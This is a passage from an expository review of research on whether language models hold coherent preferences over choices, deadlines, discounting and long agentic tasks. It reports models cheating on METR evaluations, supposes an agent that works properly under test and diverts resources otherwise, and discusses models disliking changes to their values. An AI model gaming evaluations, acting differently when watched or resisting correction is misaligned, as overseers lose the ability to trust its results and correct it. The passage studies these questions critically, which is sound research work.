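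Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others often affected the models' choice between those two, though it should not have. The table gives three of Buchanan and Foster's measures for five of the models, where 1 is a perfect score. All five always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk.

| Model | Third choice agrees with the first two | Identical portfolios treated alike | Odds unaffected by a worse third option |
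|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

On a single menu, a score of 0.122 in the last column would mean the odds between the first two portfolios had changed by a factor of about 15. Such a shift usually affects how strongly a model prefers one portfolio rather than which one it prefers.

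Llama scores high in the last two columns, but much of this apparent consistency may reflect weak preferences. Both measures depend on the size of a change in the odds, so a model that answered almost at random would score close to 1 on both. An extra percentage point of return shifts Llama's log odds by only 0.04, compared with 1.5 for Gemma 4.

Developers can train some of these faults away. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama towards chosen levels of risk aversion, penalising them for favouring an option because of its position or reacting to a worse third option. Both versions came very close to their targets on new menus and treated identical portfolios almost equally. In the more risk-averse version, though, 5 of 120 chains of choices now ended in a cycle.

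### Options a model cannot compare

Forced choice also prevents the agent from saying that it can't compare the two options, which is the answer that matters most for completeness. The candidate in the sure-loss argument had no preference between a post at home and one abroad, even after the salary at home rose by $100. If she had to say "A" or "B", she might always name whichever option came first. Averaging over both orders would then make her look indifferent at both salaries.

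A good fit wouldn't reveal the gap either. Suppose the home posts have utilities of 0 and 1 with very little variation, while the post abroad has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. The formula then predicts that she picks the better home post over the worse one almost every time, but picks either of them over the post abroad about half the time. These predictions match her preferences, but the model represents them as a single noisy utility function. To tell a gap from indifference, researchers have to improve one option slightly and check whether the even split disappears. Even then, noise in the answers can hide a small change in preference.

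Both papers use "completeness" to mean something else. In *Utility Engineering*, it means that a model answers decisively and gives the same answer when the wording changes. Buchanan and Foster use it for the probability that the model answers with one of the permitted letters. A model can score perfectly on either measure because the format forces it to choose.

### Means and deadlines

In the planning argument, an agent must rank end results and also value earlier states by what they lead to. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible endings. For example, one starting state might lead to the good ending with a probability of 70 per cent and the other with 20 per cent. If the good ending has a utility of 1 and the bad one 0, the starting states should have utilities of 0.7 and 0.2. For each scenario, the team looked for values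 of the two endings that best explained a model's utilities for all four states. A good fit isn't guaranteed, because two values have to account for four utilities.

The fit improved with capability. It was much worse when the team replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. They conclude that models value some states as means to others. But a model that valued hard work and promotion each for its own sake could show the same result, because its utilities would roughly match the realistic probabilities but not the unrealistic ones. An agent that valued hard work only as a means would value it less if it learned that working hard reduced its chance of promotion.

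This is still the closest any of the three studies comes to testing the Bellman condition. But it covers a single transition in which the agent makes no choice, so it can't show whether a model's errors would cancel or add up over many steps.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models avoid plans that can't succeed in time. Each of their 960 prompts offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most prompts also gave a deadline. The researchers varied the deadline, the larger sum, the order, the labels and the framing, and gave every prompt to each of the 30 models.

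Here, "coherent" means that the model does not choose a payment that would arrive after the deadline. The informative cases are those with deadlines of one, two or five years, because only the six-month payment arrives in time. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year payment in these cases, and what they chose at longer deadlines.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
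|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 92% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

The first two are small models from the Chinese company Alibaba. For deadlines of one to five years, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 almost always chose whichever option came first, and it chose the same payment in both orders in at most 6 per cent of cases. Averaging over both orders would make the model look indifferent, when it had actually failed to use the deadline, since one of the two payments would arrive too late. This suggests that an order effect doesn't always mean indifference.

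The older Qwen3-4B responded more smoothly to the deadline but in the wrong direction, choosing the late payment increasingly often as the deadline moved from one year to five. It was coherent only 24 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. Several large commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, scored 95 to 100 per cent.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models applied a simple cutoff, treating anything under ten years as short-term, without working out which payment would arrive in time. These models almost never chose the ten-year payment when the deadline was under ten years, and nearly always chose it when the deadline was exactly ten. The main sign of a cutoff is that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to choose according to the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years.

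That evidence is weak for Claude Opus 4.7, which gave the same answer in both orders 98 per cent of the time at those deadlines. The later payment always came after ten years, so a model that checked the dates would switch at a ten-year deadline, as would a model with a fixed cutoff at ten. Moving that payment to three years would help to separate the two explanations, because the model with the fixed cutoff would still switch at ten. At 20 and 50 years both payments arrive in time, so a model that follows the order doesn't violate the deadline, though order is a strange reason to turn down at least five times as much money.

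When the prompt gave no deadline, some apparent preferences also depended on the order of the options. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year payment 62 per cent of the time overall, but 100 per cent of the time when that payment came second and 23 per cent when it came first. GPT-5.4 did respond to the amounts, choosing the later payment 62.5 per cent of the time when it was $100,000 (a return of about 18 per cent a year) and every time when it was $300,000.

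Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's failure to use long spans of time in its choices doesn't seem to come from a lack of information about them. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the model's internal activity represents time spans in order, from seconds to centuries. A simple classifier reading one of its layers could distinguish short-term from long-term orientation with 99 per cent accuracy. Just before the model begins its reply, this ordered information is reduced to a signal for one option or the other. Adding a fixed pattern to a layer's activity multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4.

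### Discount curves

Mazeika and colleagues also measured how models discount future money. Each question offered a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, the team estimated the sum at which the model would be indifferent. For example, if $1,250 in a year is as good as $1,000 now, money a year away has a weight of 0.8.

GPT-4o's discount weights closely followed a hyperbolic curve and fit an exponential curve poorly. More capable models fit the hyperbolic curve better and the exponential curve worse. This trend covers only models whose answers gave a consistent curve, because the team left out the rest.

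They take this as a sign that larger models put considerable weight on the future, because hyperbolic curves give distant outcomes more weight than exponential curves do. That is true only of curves that agree at some earlier point. If both curves give a weight of 0.8 at 12 months, the hyperbolic weight at 60 months is 0.44 and the exponential one is 0.33. But a steep hyperbolic curve, 1/(1 + D) with D in months, gives a weight of only 0.016 at 60 months, while an exponential curve with a monthly factor of 0.99 gives 0.55. Measuring how much weight a model puts on the future therefore requires knowing the steepness of its curve as well as its shape.

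The shape of the discount curve matters more for whether a model would keep to a plan. A model that reapplied a hyperbolic curve at each date would reverse some of its choices as the payments came closer, like the agent that planned to wait for $130.

This experiment could not detect such a reversal, because every question included an immediate payment. A direct test would be to offer the model the same two payments when both are far off and again when the earlier one is due. There is some reason to expect reversals. If a model's weights don't change and the prompt gives only the delays, the model will answer with the same probabilities whatever the date. Its preferences are then time-invariant in Millner and Heal's sense, so if it discounts hyperbolically, they can't also be time consistent. But a model that can read its earlier plan might stick to it, as a resolute agent would, and asking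 the questions separately can't show whether it does.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured how steeply the models discounted later payments, using a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. They assumed a hyperbolic discount curve, 1/(1 + kD), where D is the delay in days and a larger k means less patience. They also tested the two Qwen models more thoroughly by raising or lowering the later payment until the model changed its answer, up to a limit of 20 times the immediate payment.

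| Respondent and method | k | Value today of $100 in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude, questionnaire | 0.0016 | $86 |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | 0.0025 | $80 |
| People in a control group, questionnaire | 0.013 | $43 |
| Qwen3-4B, search for the switching point (mean) | 0.076 | $12 |
| Qwen3-8B, search for the switching point (mean) | 0.084 | $11 |

Qwen3-4B is about five times as patient as people by the questionnaire, but nearly six times less patient by the average of the search results. A few extreme answers raise that average, and the median of 0.018 is close to the human figure. The search found a switching point for Qwen3-8B in only 8 of the 27 questions. The paper's headline claim that language models discount the future several times less steeply than people therefore depends on the questionnaire. The team gives no other evidence for Gemini and Claude.

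Having the models reason before answering didn't reliably help. Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and its explanation was that the money would be available immediately. Qwen3-8B, playing a patient addicted to heroin, chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately, and its explanation described the wait as practice in controlling impulses. These are small models, and larger ones might do better. But even a discount curve that fits one set of questions well may not describe a stable preference.

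### Many separate choices

The forced choices would matter more for behaviour if they predicted what models choose when they can answer freely. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The most capable models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. This is well above chance if there are many options, but the score doesn't show whether the models' other answers were close seconds or far worse.

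GPT-4o's answers about human lives can also depend on how the question is asked. Its forced choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, but the team notes that the same model may deny valuing one country's people more than another's if asked directly. This difference matters for an agent that distributes aid, because its spending could follow either answer, and neither was obtained by observing how the model spends money.

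Even a model whose separate choices all fit one utility function can do badly by that function over many choices. Buchanan and Foster approximate each model's preferences with

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is a portfolio's expected return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. They estimate β at about 0.007 for GPT-4o. Suppose GPT-4o has to invest a fund in 100 equal parts, one at a time. For each part, it can choose an asset with an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, or one with 10 per cent and 30. It doesn't know about the other 99 choices, so it treats each part as if it were the whole portfolio.

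| Choice | V for one part on its own | V for all 100 parts together |
|---|---|---|
| Safer asset every time | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Riskier asset every time | 3.0 | 9.2 |

GPT-4o should choose the safer asset each time. But if the returns are independent, most of the risk cancels out across the fund, and the riskier assets are much better by the same utility function. The choices are consistent with one another but together form a dominated strategy. To avoid it, the model would need information that the choices belong together and would have to evaluate them as one plan. A test that puts each question in a new session removes this information. Buchanan and Foster limit their claims to the preference a model shows in a single step, before deliberation, and leave open whether it persists through longer reasoning.

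Mazeika and colleagues tested whether preferences drift as a session gets longer by placing questions at ten points in growing software-engineering logs. The average utilities of seven sampled outcomes barely changed. This is useful evidence of stability, but the logs were unrelated to those outcomes. In a long project, a model reads its own earlier decisions and their results, which give it reasons to change course.

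Mazeika and colleagues also asked about outcomes in which a model's own preferences would later reverse. More capable models disliked these outcomes more, particularly when the reversal affected a strong preference. This fits Omohundro's argument about self-modification, but Mazeika and colleagues say that their result doesn't show that current models resist attempts to change their values. The result also doesn't show concern for the distant future. A model could dislike the idea of changing its preferences, just as it dislikes an asteroid strike, without planning to prevent either.

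## Experiments and observations on long runs of reasoning and action

A model that ranks outcomes consistently when asked to compare two at a time might still take actions that undermine each other over a task of several hundred steps. To find out, researchers have to give it the same task many times and check whether it makes the same errors each time.

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues studied the errors of models that reason at length before they answer or act. A capable agent with the wrong goal should fail consistently, because it keeps steering towards the same wrong result, while an agent that acts incoherently should fail differently each time. They measured how far the models' errors fit each description. They did the work partly through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

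### Dividing error into bias and variance

Suppose a model tries to repair a program 30 times, and ten automatic tests check each attempt. If the model passes a given test in a share p of its attempts, its average error on that test is 1 − p, which splits into two parts:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

The error has two parts, squared bias and variance. The squared bias measures how far the model's average result is from a perfect one, and the variance measures how much single results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the average variance across all the tests divided by the average error.

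| Model | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same test and passes the other nine | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes each test 90 per cent of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Passes each test 99 per cent of the time | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

For pass-or-fail tests, error-incoherence is the probability that a fresh attempt would pass a test the model has just failed. The model in the top row would fail again, while the one below it would probably pass. Error-incoherence doesn't measure how many errors a model makes. The model in the bottom row makes a tenth as many errors as the one above it, but a larger share of its errors is random.

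In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about current models. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), the broad MMLU exam, 500 programming problems from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about the models' attitudes to matters such as being switched off.

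They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the two exams, they used ten different sets of worked examples and made three attempts with each, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt. They picked this question because it was among the most variable, but it shows that averaging a model's stated preferences can obscure large differences between attempts.

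### Longer runs, larger models and averaged answers

The most robust finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a run on every type of task, whether length was measured in words of reasoning or in actions.

Since models reason longer about harder questions, the team also compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at the median length and found that the longer half were about as accurate as the shorter half but had much higher error-incoherence. The same was true of programming runs with more actions. Error-incoherence can differ even when accuracy is equal. For example, if short attempts always pass one test and always fail another, while long attempts pass each test half the time, both groups pass half the tests, but error-incoherence is 0 for the short attempts and 0.5 for the long ones.

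Model size had a less consistent effect. The team sorted the MMLU questions by how long one of the larger Qwen3 models reasoned about them. The errors of larger models were less random than those of smaller ones on questions that needed little reasoning, but more random on questions that needed the most. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell more slowly on the harder questions. On the hardest MMLU questions, randomness also rose slightly with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models. Across the Qwen3 models, the length of reasoning predicted error-incoherence much better than size did.

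Averaging several attempts makes errors less random, because averaging E independent attempts divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. With a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, error-incoherence is 0.75 for a single attempt and 0.23 for an average of ten. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the 1/E rule with o4-mini, averaging up to 32 answers. Similar cancelling of errors can keep the loss from inconsistent stored values well below the worst-case bound in the planning argument. But an agent can't average several attempts at an action it can't undo, such as sending a payment.

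Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers, to imitate an optimiser, a simple program that looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface by repeatedly taking a step of fixed length downhill. After training on thousands of the optimiser's routes, each network had to find the lowest point by itself from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps from each. Larger networks did better, and bias shrank faster than variance as network size increased. They conclude that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

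The set-up makes this conclusion less secure. The networks always gave their most probable output, so a network that started twice from the same point would take the same route both times. The variance in this experiment is therefore the spread between different starting points, not between repeated attempts. The original optimiser also takes steps of a fixed length, so it overshoots the bottom and never quite settles there. Even a perfect imitation of it would probably leave a small error, nearly all of it variance.

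### What experts mean by coherence

The idea behind these experiments came from an earlier survey by one of the team, Sohl-Dickstein (2023). He suspected that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, and recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning to test this. Four of them listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell any of them his hypothesis.

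In Sohl-Dickstein's survey, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, whether they were living creatures, organisations or machine learning models. Participants largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, which Sohl-Dickstein takes as a reason to doubt what the coherence rankings measure. He calls the survey a pilot experiment and its results suggestive rather than definitive.

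Part of the trouble may lie in the question. He asked how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour, how well its behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoided undermining itself. A commenter on the critical essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thinks that talk of a single utility function or set of goals suggests an agent that wants something simple and specific. On that reading, a thermostat is more coherent than Google. But a company can pursue a long and complicated list of aims without its departments working against one another, and someone who keeps making and breaking the same resolution undermines herself although her goal is simple.

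Sohl-Dickstein himself also raises the possibility that people find the goals of intelligent creatures harder to make out. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone and look less so only because we understand fewer of its actions.

The survey is therefore evidence about how a few experts use a word. It didn't measure preferences, so it couldn't show that intelligent agents have preferences that no utility function fits. Lower coherence also doesn't imply less success. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share of that ability it uses coherently. An entity with three times the ability and half the coherence would then be one and a half times as effective.

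### Objections to the Hot Mess study

The essay's main objection is that error-incoherence has little to do with the coherence of an agent's goals. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of zero. A nearly perfect model might have a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Almost all its error would be random, but the error would be so small that the model could pursue almost any goal effectively. A commenter adds that random behaviour is sometimes the best policy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move at random a third of the time can't be beaten on average, but her results vary from game to game.

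A co-author of the study replied under the essay that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for very capable systems, and promised revisions. The current version of the paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

Another commenter defends the study's relevance, arguing that if training produced a very capable system with the wrong objective, its failures should be consistent, because it would know how to get what it wanted and have little reason to act at random. Highly variable failures would then be some evidence against that kind of system. This seems right for an agent that pursues its goal openly. But an agent might do its work properly whenever it could be under test and divert resources at other times. During a test it would make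 only unintentional mistakes. If those were random, its error-incoherence would be close to 1, the same as for an agent with no hidden goal.

Another objection is that the link with length may come from the questions rather than the models. Some critics think harder tasks almost inevitably cause more random mistakes. This claim is too strong, because a hard question can also lead a model to the same wrong answer every time, as a common misconception does with people. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question answers part of the objection, but it leaves another possible explanation. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can support any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more, whichever model produced them.

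When the team increased the length of reasoning directly, by giving models a larger budget, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself made errors more random, error-incoherence should have risen. A more likely explanation for the link between long reasoning and incoherence is that a model both reasons longer and varies more when it is unsure, although larger budgets may also help it notice and correct mistakes. Nobody directly varied the number of actions in the programming tasks, so the finding about long runs of action could still reflect an effect of length.

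A third criticism is that the measure combines failures with different causes. An agent that wrecks a database late in a project may have lost track of a warning it read at the start, never looked for a warning that was easy to find, or weighed the warning and decided wrongly. Repeating the warning just before the decision, or prompting the agent to look for information before it acts, could distinguish these cases. If neither changed what the agent did, the fault would more probably lie in how it weighs outcomes. Critics have proposed these tests without reporting results. Only the last of the three failures concerns preferences. An agent that weighed the warning wrongly every time would add to the bias, not the variance.

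Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a clear target, such as a correct answer or a test that a program should pass, so it can't measure open-ended or hidden goals. They believe that their tasks gave the models suitable targets. They worry that if developers train a system towards the wrong target, this systematic error will come to dominate as the system improves, because the other errors will shrink. They don't investigate why error-incoherence rises with length.

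They do give a general reason to expect incoherence: systems that optimise one fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems that change over time. The critical essay convincingly replies that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare among all possible systems, yet training routinely produces them because it doesn't pick systems at random.

### How long a task models can finish

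METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures agents' success on long tasks rather than what their errors consist of. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human expert needs. The 50 per cent time horizon is the expert time at which that chance is one half, so it measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs.

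METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them independently. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Success on such tasks is evidence that an agent can carry out many steps that depend on each other.

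In January 2026, METR (2026) put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 117 to 480. In May it put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR corrected an error in its calculations in March, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the correction is far too small to explain the difference. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January set would take a person eight hours or more, and for 26 of those METR had to estimate the human time instead of measuring it.

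The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) published in June, depended mostly on how to treat attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

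METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement of the model's abilities. The spread is also relevant to the Hot Mess study. A model that cheats on the same task every time always fails under METR's usual rule and always succeeds under the rule in the bottom row. Whether its behaviour counts as a systematic error or no error therefore depends on which target the observer chooses.

### Why success and random error can rise together

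Models can finish much longer tasks than they could a year earlier, while a larger share of their errors may be random. These trends are compatible. Suppose each step carries the same small chance of a slip that ruins the task, and the agent otherwise does everything right. For a single pass-or-fail task, error-incoherence equals the success rate, so the percentages below give both.

| Steps in the task | One slip in 100 steps | One slip in 1,000 steps |
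|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 69 | 50% | 93% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 693 | 0.1% | 50% |

When the agent slips one-tenth as often, the length of task it completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, and its error-incoherence on 500-step tasks rises from under 1 per cent to 61 per cent. Only the agent's reliability differs between the two columns; its aims are the same.

The table also shows a weakness of the measure. Within each column, error-incoherence falls as the tasks get longer, although every failure is due to chance. An agent that slips on average once in 100 steps will almost always slip somewhere in a task of 500, so it fails almost every time, and the measure counts this consistent failure as bias. Independent, fatal slips would therefore make error-incoherence fall with length, whereas Hägele and colleagues found that it rises. Their result probably depends on something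 else, such as mistakes that spoil only part of the work, or questions that a model answers differently on different attempts.

METR's page gives a rough way to check how random failures are on tasks near a model's limit. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The agent's time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes on the older set of tasks used in this example. If it passed the mixed tasks half the time, it failed half of all attempts, and variance, the random part of its error, made up only a sixth of the total. That share could not exceed about 17 per cent at any success rate on the mixed tasks.

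Most of this agent's error therefore counts as bias, but a wrong goal is only one possible cause. The agent may instead have lacked a skill that some tasks required, or those tasks may have had so many steps that it always made a mistake somewhere. To find out which, one would have to look at what happened during the runs.

### Running a business and keeping a goal

Business simulations let researchers follow an agent through one very long task. *Vending-Bench* (Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine to run. An agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, and has to find products, order stock, set prices and collect its earnings. Each of these decisions is simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. The researchers chose in advance to score each run by what the business is worth at the end.

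Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, made the most money, averaging about $2,200 over five runs, but in its worst run it finished with less than the $500 it started with. Every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders they had placed, or became absorbed in irrelevant problems, and they rarely recovered. These breakdowns didn't clearly coincide with the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) filling up, so running out of room for old information doesn't seem to explain them. However, a model can also overlook information that is still in its context window.

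The same model did far better in some runs than in others from the same starting position, so the worse runs were a loss by the standard of the task. This gap doesn't show that the model's preferences were inconsistent, since an agent that orders more stock because it has forgotten its last order may value money exactly as it did before.

Tests of goal drift address preferences more directly, because they check whether an agent still acts on its original goal after a long run. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Rauno Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents an explicit goal, then exposed them to competing objectives. The best performer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some degree, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns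 already in the text as it got longer.

An agent that drifts in this way without learning anything that would justify the change isn't time consistent. Its error-incoherence might still be low, because if it drifted towards the same competing objective in every run, its failures would all be alike and would count as bias. An agent with a stable wrong goal would get the same score, so telling the two apart requires comparing behaviour early and late in a run.

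These simulations used models that are now old, and their designers chose both the goals and the pressures. More recent evidence comes from METR's August 2026 review of a real incident in which many AI agents kept up a shared effort.
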